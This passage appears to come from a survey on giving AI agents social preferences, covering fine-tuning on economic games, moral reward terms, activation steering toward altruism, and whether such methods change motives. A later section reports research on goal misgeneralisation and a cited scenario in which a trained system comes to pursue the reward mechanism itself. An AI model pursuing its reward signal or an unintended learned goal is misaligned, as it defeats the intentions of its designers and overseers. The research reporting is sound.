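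Lu and colleagues also tested the models in two situations far from the training games. In the first, a self-driving car must either hit pedestrians or sacrifice its passengers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the self-interested version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 87.5 when riding with a coworker and 20 when riding with a family member. The moral version's ratings were 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues take the drop from 87.5 to 20 as a sign of self-interest, but the model was asked to imagine itself as a passenger in both cases. A purely self-interested buyer should want a car that protects its passengers whoever else is in it, and the self-interested version rated such a car close to 0 both times.

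In the second, two models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. The moral version set the lowest prices of the three models when the prompt emphasised long-run profit, though still above 1.47, and went slightly below 1.47 when the prompt emphasised competition. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences could therefore reduce collusion between pricing algorithms. But the formula predicts that these preferences would raise prices. Both firms earn more at high prices, so a firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more. With κ at 0.5 for both firms, the one-round equilibrium price is about 1.71.

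The fine-tuning changed behaviour well outside the prisoner's dilemma. The two versions differed consistently, but often not in the way their utility functions imply. The 400 examples may have strengthened a general association with fair or selfish conduct more than they taught the models to calculate utility. The pricing results come from only three runs per condition.

### Putting the preference in the reward

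The other approach is older. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got nothing. The prompt showed the payoff table and both players' last moves, with the moves labelled "action1" and "action2". The model had to answer with one of these labels and no reasoning, and it lost 6 points for any other answer.

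| Reward | What the model receives each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
| Utilitarian | Its own points plus the opponent's |
| Norm-based | −3 for defecting on an opponent who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Combined | Its own points, minus 3 for breaking the norm |

The utilitarian reward is reward mixing with a weight of 1 on others' rewards. The norm-based reward does not depend on outcomes and penalises one kind of action. It is easier to apply because the trainer needs to know only the opponent's last move, not the opponent's payoff.

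Against an opponent that played tit for tat, the model with the selfish reward learned to defect. Cooperating with such an opponent earns more points over repeated rounds, but the model was probably rewarded only for its points in the current round. With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate. With the norm-based reward, it almost never defected on a cooperator, and it also came to cooperate more generally, which the norm doesn't require. With the combined reward, it defected about half the time but rarely broke the norm.

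Tennant and colleagues also switched a model from the selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training. The model then defected less, and in later tests it played much like models trained on the moral reward from the start.

They then tested the models on four other games with new names for the moves, including Stag Hunt, Chicken and Defective Coordination. The models with the norm-based reward kept to the norm in all of them. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, including in Defective Coordination, where cooperating lowers the players' total, which it had been trained to raise.

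The training game explains why, because cooperating in it adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does (6 instead of 4, or 4 instead of 2). Training therefore gave the same full reward to a model that always cooperates as to one that adds up the points and aims for a high total. The models' behaviour also depended partly on particular words, since they played differently when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" in a test.

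### Beyond games

An and Du (2025) object in *MoralReason* that both kinds of fine-tuning used only games and neglected the model's reasoning, and that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to prove much. They used 680 short moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions on which human annotators had disagreed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote how a utilitarian, a deontologist (who follows duties and prohibitions) and a virtue ethicist would reason about each dilemma and which action each would choose. An and Du then trained Qwen-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with rewards for both the choice and the reasoning.

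On dilemmas the model had not seen, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for the utilitarian framework and 0.450 for the deontological one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some evidence that a model can learn to apply a moral outlook to new cases, but these cases came from the same dataset and the same model had labelled them. The deontological choice was the first of the two actions in about 75% of the test dilemmas, so a habit of picking the first action could account for part of the deontological gain.

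Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used moral rewards to train models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The largest became more, but not fully, resistant to prompts that pushed it to adopt an immoral character, and its score on a test of moral judgement fell by about 11 percentage points.

### How finely a preference can be set

In both approaches, the designer can freely choose a number, such as κ or the weight on the other player's points, but training can only teach a model the differences that show up in its training games. In Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player needs a weight of at least 1/3 to cooperate in a single round, whether the opponent cooperates or defects. Weights of 0.4 and 1 both favor cooperation, and weights of 0 and 0.3 both favor defection, so a designer couldn't use this game alone to train a model to have a weight of 0.6.

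Varying the payoffs, as Lu and colleagues did, helps narrow down κ because each set of payoffs has its own threshold. But a single example can still leave a wide range. In the worked example above, any κ from about 0.07 to just under 1 gives the same answer. Lu and colleagues chose their examples to distinguish a Kantian from an altruist, not a κ of 0.5 from one of 0.4.

They also estimated the preferences that best fit each model's choices after training. The moral version's estimated κ was 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but its estimated aversion to being ahead was 0.44 instead of the target of 0. The self-interested version's κ rose from 0.05 before training to 0.17, although its target was 0. A designer can push a model in a chosen direction, but there is little evidence yet that training can set a precise value. A good test would be to train a series of models with different target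 values and check whether their behaviour follows.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over supervised training in games that nobody can solve in advance, because the designer only has to score the outcome. To write a supervised example, the designer must know the right answer, and there is no formula for the best message to send in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of both players' points in that game. Pairs of these agents averaged 49.9 points out of a possible 50, but against greedy agents they got 17.5 points and their opponents got 50.6.

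### Would anyone use it?

Those last numbers are a reason a company might not want to train its agent this way. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *CoopEval* that prosocial prompts and fine-tuning depend on users or model providers being ethical enough to apply them. Competition works against this, since agents that learn to maximise their own payoff in a one-off dilemma tend to learn to defect. All six recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout in single-round dilemmas.

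Some researchers propose changing the situation instead of the agent. They tried having players meet repeatedly, showing them a partner's past behaviour, and letting them hand the decision to a neutral mediator or sign contracts with payments attached. Contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which the strategies with the highest payoffs spread.

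Some kinds of training can benefit even a selfish owner. Piche and colleagues' results for Trust-and-Split can be read as a game between two owners who each decide how to train their agent. The figures are average points per round.

| Training method | Both owners use it | Only one uses it | Neither uses it (both agents greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 49.9 each | 17.5, and 50.6 for the greedy agent | 27.5 each |
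| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 each | 26.2, and 30.0 for the greedy agent | 27.5 each |

With summed rewards, the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better with a greedy agent whatever the other does. With Advantage Alignment, they are in a Stag Hunt. An owner who expects the other to use it should use it too, scoring 41.6 instead of 30.0, and using it alone lowers the score by only 1.3 points. On these figures, it is worth adopting if there is at least a 10% chance that the other owner has. Greedy agents also have an incentive to cooperate with it, since a new selfish agent learned to do so when Piche and colleagues trained it against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent.

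This answers the objection only where the same agents meet repeatedly, because an Advantage Alignment agent protects itself by withdrawing its help in later rounds. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners kept changing. The method is also unreliable so far. Two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs broke down when Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo, a model from another family. For one-off meetings between strangers' agents, an owner still needs either a contract or a reason other than profit.

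## Shifting a language model's activations toward altruism

Activation steering alters the numbers that pass through a model's network while it runs, without changing the model's weights as fine-tuning does. A designer can switch steering on for a single conversation, adjust its strength, or reverse it. It requires access to the model's internals, so researchers have mostly tried it on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

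### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds an adjustment to each number. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into probabilities for the next token.

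To find a direction, a researcher gives the model pairs of texts that differ only in the trait of interest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a question offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, with one copy ending in the impatient answer and the other in the patient one. The researcher subtracts the activations at one answer from those at the other. Averaging the differences over many pairs largely cancels out the details of particular questions, so the average reflects what impatient answers have in common.

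Suppose that each list had only three numbers, and that the activations averaged (2, 1, 0) for generous answers and (0, 1, 1) for selfish ones. The difference, (2, 0, −1), is the steering vector. While the model answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

new activations = old activations + β × steering vector

At β = 0.5, activations of (1, 1, 1) become (2, 1, 0.5). A positive β should make the model more generous and a negative β more selfish. The researcher then measures the model's choices at several values of β.

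Any large enough disturbance might change a model's choices, so careful researchers also test a random vector of the same size as the steering vector. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this with a Gemma model that had to pick one of two tasks. Steering along a "preference vector" moved the probability that the model picked the steered task from about 0.01 to 0.99, although the vector was at most 6% of the typical activation size. The random vector had no effect.

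### Contrast vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

A steering vector made by subtracting averages is called a contrast vector. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell from the activations alone which kind of answer the model is giving. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights form the steering direction. A probe can give little weight to an activation that differs on average between the two kinds of answer but also varies a lot within each, while a contrast vector includes the full difference.

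A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on a model's activations over a large amount of ordinary text. It learns to express any list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction and often corresponds to a recognisable subject. One feature in an autoencoder for Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, has the label "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". Contrast vectors and probes start from examples of a trait the researcher has already chosen. An autoencoder's features exist before that choice, so a researcher can also look up which ones are active when the model makes a surprising choice.

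### From one word in a prompt to the trust game

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder to find what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give money away. In a dictator game, the model divided 100 dollars with an anonymous player. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as "a generous decision maker", 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous", and 46.4% with neither word. People give about 28% on average.

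At each of the model's 32 layers, Zhang and colleagues took the difference in activations between the generous and selfish prompts and projected it onto each feature's direction. They repeated this for eight rewordings of the prompt pair, which used other sums of money and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". Of the autoencoder's roughly 8 million features, they kept only those that were among the 1,000 strongest in their layer for all nine pairs and whose projections always had the same sign. From these they took the 2,048 strongest.

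To test whether the features cause the giving, they ran the model on one prompt while replacing the features' values with their values from the other prompt. They had first sorted the features by the tasks that activate them. A group of 327, which they call System 1, was more active on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and a group of 328, System 2, was more active on multi-step reasoning tasks such as school mathematics. With the generous prompt, setting the System 2 features to their values from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap between the two prompts. The same swap lowered it by 1.0 point for the System 1 features and by 0.6 for a random set of the remaining features.

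They then built a steering vector from these 655 features by multiplying each feature's direction by the change in its value between the selfish and generous prompts and adding up the results. Steering at a strength of 1 adds the full vector to the model's activations, and steering at −1 subtracts it. They used the same vector in other games, with a prompt that gave the model no character.

In the trust game, the model could send any part of 100 dollars to a partner, who received triple that amount. It sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Its contributions to a public good and its offers in the ultimatum game also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

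As a placebo, Zhang and colleagues steered the model while it answered three reasoning puzzles. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answers barely changed, so the vector does not simply push every number up or down. However, the model may be fairly sure of a puzzle's one right answer, which is probably harder to shift than a preference about how much to give away. A stricter placebo would be to have the model choose an amount that affects nobody else. Zhang and colleagues did steer the model on choices about risky investments and delayed payments, but they chose these because such preferences may be related to altruism, so a change there would be hard to interpret.

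### What the features might represent

Zhang and colleagues also interpreted the features by looking at the words that each one makes the model more likely to write. Among the features they linked to strategy, 67.4% promoted self-interested words and 32.6% promoted words about fairness. The fairness features were mostly in the System 2 group. The researchers suggest that fairness in the model depends on something like deliberation, in line with theories that people have to restrain selfish impulses to be generous. Among the features linked to emotion, 89.9% were negative, and the researchers suggest that the model's altruism may have more to do with avoiding guilt than with the pleasure of giving. They caution that their labels are descriptive and do not establish a humanlike process.

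The suggestion about guilt is weak because changing the emotion features had little effect on how much the model gave. The strategy features did affect giving, but their labels are questionable. A feature counted as self-interested if it promoted words such as "zero", "0" or "minimal", and as fair if it promoted "split", "half" or "50". When a player divides 100 dollars, 0 is the selfish answer and 50 is the fair one, so a feature that promotes "50" may represent only the answer the model is about to give, not any reasoning about fairness.

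Results from two of the other games raise the same doubt. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of each dollar reached the recipient, and positive steering increased giving even when only a quarter or a tenth arrived. A player who put a fixed weight on the other's payoff would give when a tenth arrived only if that weight were above 10. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept, but an altruist would accept any offer, since a rejection hurts both players. Concern for the other player's payoff explains neither result, while a strong dislike of inequality could explain both, as could a shift away from zero towards the middle of the range.

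### Steering away from altruism

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a contrast vector for altruism in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B from moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a coworker, rather than from the games they tested. The model answered 50 dilemmas under five instructions that favoured helping others and five that favoured self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each answer was, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the two answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They averaged the activations at layer 20 of 28 over each whole answer and took the difference between the altruistic and self-interested answers.

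Steering worked best at strengths between 0 and 3. In the dictator game, the model gave 15 dollars out of 100 without steering and 55 at a strength of 3. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering and 1.1 times at a strength of 3, while "utility" became ten times less common.

Steering away from altruism had a weaker and less regular effect. The model became slightly more self-interested down to a strength of −2, but at stronger negative settings it offered more money again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions in the model's activations, so that subtracting altruism does not produce selfishness. They saw another sign of this before steering, when a prompt telling the model to favour itself left its answers' altruism ratings, and its activations' position along the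 altruism vector, about the same as with no instruction. Either the model is self-interested by default, or the vector captures altruism but not its opposite.

### One scale or several

Measuring social value orientation as a single angle assumes that competitors, individualists, prosocials and altruists can all be placed on one scale. If a model's activations contained such a scale, adding a vector along it would make the model more generous and subtracting that vector would make it more selfish. The two studies differ on whether this happens.

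| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
| Source of the vector | One word changed in a dictator game | Instructions for answering moral dilemmas |
| Share given in the dictator game without steering | 46.4% | 15% |
| Steering towards altruism | Trust investment rises from 16.4% to 43.2% | Dictator giving rises from 15% to 55% |
| Steering away from altruism | Trust investment falls to 2.8% | Dictator giving falls slightly, then rises |

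The models' different defaults may explain part of the disagreement. Llama gave almost as much with no instruction as with the generous one, so most of the difference between its two prompts came from the selfish one. For Qwen, most of it came from the generous one. Each vector may therefore mainly capture how the model departs from its own default.

The evidence from Qwen for two separate directions is also weaker than it looks. The model could lower its giving by only 15 dollars but raise it by 85, so steering away from altruism would have a smaller effect even if selfishness and altruism were opposite ends of a single scale. This doesn't explain why giving rose again at steering strengths below −2, but very strong steering also damages the model's text, which may have caused the rise. A more direct test would build one vector from the default to the altruistic answers and another from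 the default to the selfish ones. If there is a single scale, the two vectors should point in opposite directions.

Psychologists already had reason to doubt that one number can describe social preferences, because some prosocial people want equality and others want the largest total payoff. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a separate activation direction for each of four traits in Llama 3 8B. The model played 240 dictator games five times each, choosing between two ways of dividing money. The coefficients below estimate how strongly each trait shaped its choices.

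| Trait | No steering | Single contrast direction | IDEEA | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Averse to differences | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Self-interested | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Favours the total | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

IDEEA prepares several directions for each trait and uses the one that best fits the model's current activations. The short prompt named the character to play, and the detailed prompt also explained how that character decides. The detailed prompt scored highest on every trait except self-interest, where the best score, 0.88, came from adding one contrast vector at a single layer, a method not shown in the table. IDEEA and the short prompt did about equally well overall, but the comparison favours steering because the steering settings were chosen on the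 same responses that were scored.

A designer can therefore steer towards equality or towards the largest total, two goals that a single "generous" vector may mix together. But each row covers only the direction built for that trait, so the scores do not show that the traits are separate in the model. Steering towards equality may also change how much weight the model gives to the total.

Even one trait may not correspond to one direction in a model's activations. The IDEEA paper finds that the activations for truthful answers fall into several clusters, though it does not show this for social preferences. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained a method that shifts the activations differently depending on the context. They compared its average shift for each concept with an ordinary contrast vector, and the two agreed more closely for some concepts than for others. They note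 that poor agreement does not rule out some other fixed direction.

Sun and Zhang also separated how altruistic the model is from how altruistic it expects others to be. They rewrote the games so that the model predicted what the other player would give it, and built another vector for this expectation. The new vector changed the predictions more than the original altruism vector did. Ann's best choice depends on both her weight on Ben's payoff and what she expects him to do, so a designer might want to set the two separately. This result is early evidence that it is possible.

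### Steering compared with prompting

In the IDEEA results, a detailed prompt beat steering on three of the four traits, but a designer may also want to set a trait at an intermediate level. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared how well prompting and steering do this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one task, the model chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens of game currency and a 50% chance of a larger prize, with nothing otherwise. Without intervention, it switched to the gamble once the prize reached about 125 tokens.

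Small changes in the persona prompt had abrupt effects. A "barely" risk-taking persona changed nothing, while a "slightly" risk-taking one made the model take the gamble at prizes of 20 to 25, where the average win is at most 12.5 tokens. Turning up two risk-related features changed its choices more smoothly. The model began to switch at prizes of about 75, or 65 to 70 with stronger steering. The probe gave the finest control. By searching for the right strength, Fan and colleagues could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

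Fan and colleagues also tried stronger prompts, which included six worked examples with reasoning. In the lottery, the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 whether none or all of the examples took the gamble. The prompts worked well for altruism, which they measured by whether the model accepted offers in the ultimatum game. As the share of examples that accepted rose from none to all, the smallest offer the model accepted fell from about 40 tokens out of 100 to about 10. The probe moved it between 30 and 60, a range of similar width.

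Accepting an offer is a poor measure of altruism, though, because a selfish player would accept any offer above zero. Among people, social value orientation does not predict acceptance. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting *n* tokens out of 100 is worth *n* − α(100 − 2*n*) to a player who would be behind, where α measures how much the player dislikes being behind. A player whose smallest acceptable offer is 40 has an α of 2, and one whose smallest is 10 has an α of 1/8. The strong prompts may therefore have made the model less averse to being behind without changing its concern for the proposer.

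At the probe's upper limit, a threshold of 60, the model is as likely as not to refuse an offer of 60 tokens, which denies the proposer 40. Even a player who only wants to finish ahead of the proposer would accept that offer. Steering can therefore set a model's threshold to a chosen value that corresponds to no sensible preference.

Zhang and colleagues found that steering towards altruism raised the smallest offer the model would accept, whereas Fan and colleagues count a lower minimum as more altruistic. A designer who borrows an "altruism" vector therefore needs to know which choices it was derived from.

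### Too much strength, and words without deeds

Strength settings can't always be compared across studies because they multiply vectors of different sizes, so a designer has to find the usable range for each model by experiment. Sun and Zhang found that the text became less coherent beyond a strength of about 3 in either direction. The model gave similar answers on every trial, used grandiose language, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and gave reasons that did not match its choice. Fan and colleagues warn that too much steering leads to nonsense, and that turning up one feature can activate others, which may change behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites earlier studies that found side effects and poor results in situations unlike those used to build the vector.

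Even when steering leaves the text coherent, it can change the model's words more than its choices. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model had caused the other player to lose 100 dollars and chose how much to pay back. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism rating of the model's answers tripled, but the amount the model paid rose by only half.

Sun and Zhang used a forgiveness vector to steer the model in a trust game with a partner who had kept everything the last time. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's answers were rated more forgiving, but it sent less money. At high strengths, it wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around 30 dollars. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and to consider what it could gain by investing. The model's words and choices also moved in opposite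 directions in the games where it could pay to punish someone or choose between partners.

Part of this gap may come from how Sun and Zhang built the vectors. GPT-4.1-mini both selected the examples used to make each vector and rated the final answers. The vectors may therefore partly represent the kind of writing that GPT-4.1-mini rates as altruistic or forgiving, in which case steering along them would raise its ratings regardless of what the steered model does with the money.

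## Whether setting a social preference changes motives or only behaviour

When Sun and Zhang steered a model towards forgiveness, it wrote more forgivingly but sent its partner less money. Few people would say that the model had become more forgiving. Researchers disagree about what a motive is, which makes it harder to say what evidence would show that it had.

### A pattern, a cause or a part to play

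Economists, following Paul Samuelson, often treat a preference as a pattern in someone's choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, so they don't have to settle whether a model is conscious. On this view, an agent places a weight of 0.7 on others' payoffs if its choices in every game fit that weight, and there is no further question about whether it cares.

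Researchers see only some of an agent's choices, and many different preferences can fit them. For example, every weight between 0 and 0.41 on the other person's payoff gives the same slider score. If two agents would choose alike in every possible situation, however, no experiment could tell them apart, and a designer would lose nothing by treating them as the same.

Motives are harder to infer from choices when the agent may make mistakes. Suppose Ann always gives Ben as many points as she can. She may be a competent altruist, or she may want to hurt him but be so confused that she always picks the worst way to do it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that choices alone can't settle this, even if we prefer simple explanations. A researcher also has to assume something about how the agent turns wishes into choices. We can dismiss the second explanation for a person because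 we know roughly how people make mistakes, but we know much less about how language models make them.

The rival view is that a motive is something inside the agent that produces its behaviour, so different motives can produce the same behaviour. Ann may cooperate with Ben in a repeated game because she wants him to have points, because she wants him to keep cooperating, or because someone whose opinion matters to her is watching. She acts the same way in each case as long as the game continues and she is being watched. In a final round that nobody sees, only concern for Ben gives her a reason to cooperate.

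Someone who equates motives with patterns of choice can fairly reply that the final round is just one more choice to add to the pattern. This leaves the two views closer than they sound. On both, researchers should look for situations in which the candidate motives lead to different choices. The views differ over whether evidence from inside the agent could ever count on its own. So far it hasn't, because Zhang and colleagues could only tell what their altruism features did by checking how much money the model gave.

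Another possibility is that a prompted language model is playing a character. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model asked to reveal its object names one that fits its previous answers, but if the user regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits, because it had never settled on one. Likewise, a model told to be "a selfless philanthropist" may have no particular weight on others' payoffs until a game calls for one, and it may improvise a different weight in the next game.

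Gemini's explanations in Port of Mars, which went from a social value orientation angle to a type, fit this account. But a model playing a character could still have a motive, in the sense of a goal that guides its choices across situations. An actor who stayed in character through every new scene would be as predictable as the person he was playing, for as long as he had the part. A model's unprompted manner also comes from training on which answers to give, so it may be a character too, though a more persistent one. In practice, it then matters whether the character's choices stay consistent in new games and what makes the model drop the character.

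### Why a reward term need not become a goal

With learning agents, the answer can look obvious. The designer rewards the agent for other agents' apples, the agent learns to maximise its reward, and so it must want the others to have apples. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) rejects this reasoning. In the simplest version of the learning method he discusses, each update to the agent's network is

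change in the network = step size × rewards that followed the action × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward appears only as a multiplier. It strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and the network doesn't need to represent the reward. Turner imagines someone who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot has been attending to trash, so the reward strengthens its habits of recognising trash and picking it up, but doesn't automatically make it want the button to be pressed.

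Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it favours whatever goes along with reward just as strongly. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, in Cleanup, a clean river and well-fed neighbours occur together, so training doesn't favour an agent that cares about its neighbours over one that dislikes waste.

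Turner limits his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the agent adjusts its behaviour directly and doesn't plan with a model of its environment. He says he had not analysed training that starts from a language model, which is a large exception here. He grants that an agent that already makes decisions by thinking about reward will have those thoughts reinforced, and a language model has read a great deal about rewards and scores. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a scenario in which a system trained on people's ratings comes to pursue the mechanism that hands out the reward. One reply to Turner's essay agrees that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but adds that training typically searches for policies that get a lot of reward. A designer can therefore expect the social term to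 shape what the agent does in training, without knowing which of the things that accompanied the term the agent has come to pursue.

*Two notions of a goal* draws the distinction in general terms, separating the measure of success that guides an agent's learning from the states the agent acts to bring about. If an agent stops learning once it is in use, only the second still has any effect. People keep learning, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

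Experiments on goal misgeneralisation show that an agent can behave as intended in training while learning a different goal, even when the reward is correct throughout. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, rewarded an agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained it alongside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and lost points.

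*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation that this research uses. A policy misgeneralises its goal if goal-directedness explains its behaviour better than a lack of goal-directedness does, and if it earns low reward under the original objective. The paper notes that the definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low. Both conditions matter when the goal is social. An agent that helps nobody in a new game because it acts incoherently has lost its skill, and this isn't evidence about its goal. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model clearly meets the second condition, because it cooperated even where cooperating lowered the total it had been trained to raise. It less clearly meets the first, because it may only have had a habit of choosing the cooperative move.

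A social term can also fail to teach anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes models rewarded both for correct answers and for putting answers in the right format. If the problems are too hard, the model learns only the format, which is the part of the reward it can get, and its accuracy stays near zero. An agent in Cleanup is in a similar position, because the rewards from eating are easier to get than the delayed ones from cleaning.

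### Elaine and the easy exit

Psychologists have used experiments to distinguish people's motives. Someone who sees another person suffer may help in order to end that person's suffering, or to end their own distress at watching it. Walking away ends the watcher's distress, just as helping does, but it does nothing for the sufferer. So Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, varied how easy it was to walk away.

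The researchers had 44 women students watch a woman called Elaine, who was an actress on a recording, appear to receive electric shocks while she did a memory task. Elaine reacted badly, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place. In the easy-exit condition, participants had agreed to watch only the first two trials, so they could leave if they refused. In the other condition, those who refused would have to keep watching. The researchers also varied how much empathy participants were likely to feel, by showing them a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests and values were either like or unlike their own. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

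| | Elaine seems unlike the participant | Elaine seems similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to leave** | 18% | 91% |
| **Hard to leave** | 64% | 82% |

Participants who felt little in common with Elaine mostly helped only if they would otherwise have to keep watching her, as people would if they wanted to relieve their own distress. Those who felt similar to her usually helped whether or not they could leave (91% when they could, 82% when they couldn't). Each group had only 11 people, so that difference is a single person. But among participants who could leave, only 18% of those who felt dissimilar to her helped, and the gap between 18% and 91% is very unlikely to be chance.

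Critics proposed other selfish motives that could lead people to help even when leaving was easy. A participant who likes Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving, so that only helping would bring relief. Cialdini, Schaller and colleagues suggested in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. When participants were led to believe that a drug had temporarily kept their mood from changing, empathy no longer increased helping. Batson's group replied in 1989 with experiments in which empathic participants helped even though they expected their mood to improve anyway. Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help those with whom they feel a sense of oneness, which would make it unclear whether the help is for someone else at all.

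Selfish explanations have mostly fared poorly in these tests, which is good evidence that people have some altruistic motivation. But the method can only rule out selfish motives that researchers have thought of and found a way to distinguish from altruism.

### Giving when there is nobody to give to

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West removed the possibility of concern for others and checked whether the generous behaviour went away.

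In a public goods game, players can put coins into a shared pot. Suppose there are three players, and each coin put in pays 0.4 of a coin to every player. The giver loses 0.6, and the other two gain 0.8 between them. A selfish player gives nothing, while a player who puts a fixed weight on each of the others' payoffs gives everything if that weight is above 0.75 (0.6/0.8). Real players typically start by giving about half, then give less each round. Many economists think these players care about others but lose patience with free-riders.

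Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, review an experiment that casts doubt on this reading. Experimenters told participants to put virtual coins into a box that would return uncertain amounts. The participants didn't know they were playing an ordinary public goods game with one another. They put in 40–50% of their coins at first and about 15% by the sixteenth and last round, almost exactly like people who knew the rules and could see what their partners gave. People using the box can't have been giving out of kindness, because they didn't know anyone would benefit. They seem to have guessed at first and then learned from their returns.

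Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that similar averages don't prove a common cause. But they argue that anyone who attributes the giving in the ordinary game to kindness has to treat the similarity as a coincidence. They also discuss games with a return above 1, in which giving a coin benefits the giver as well as everyone else. Selfish and kind players should both give everything in these games, yet many players hold back at first and then raise their contributions only moderately. Competitive players would also hold back, since giving a coin lets the others gain on them, but such players are rare and would have no reason to give more later.

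Further experiments with the box varied the group size and the return. The table shows the weights that a player in an open version of the game would need in order to give.

| Players | Return per coin to each player | Weight on each other player needed to give | Average put into the box in the last round, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 10.3 |

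Contributions stayed high in the conditions where a mild altruist would give. In an ordinary game, these figures could reasonably lead someone to conclude that people give when it costs them little or helps many others, but users of the box knew nothing about the costs or the benefits to others. In those two conditions, a player's own coins have little visible effect on their returns, so players learn slowly. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West found the same relationship across 237 published games. When they later replaced the hidden partners with computers that gave at random, the results were similar. After 40 rounds instead of 16, final contributions in the two slow conditions fell from 9.4 to 6.2 coins and from 9.7 to 5.4.

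Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, also had people knowingly play with computers. These players fell into the same types as people playing with people, including some who matched the computers' contributions as if to be fair.

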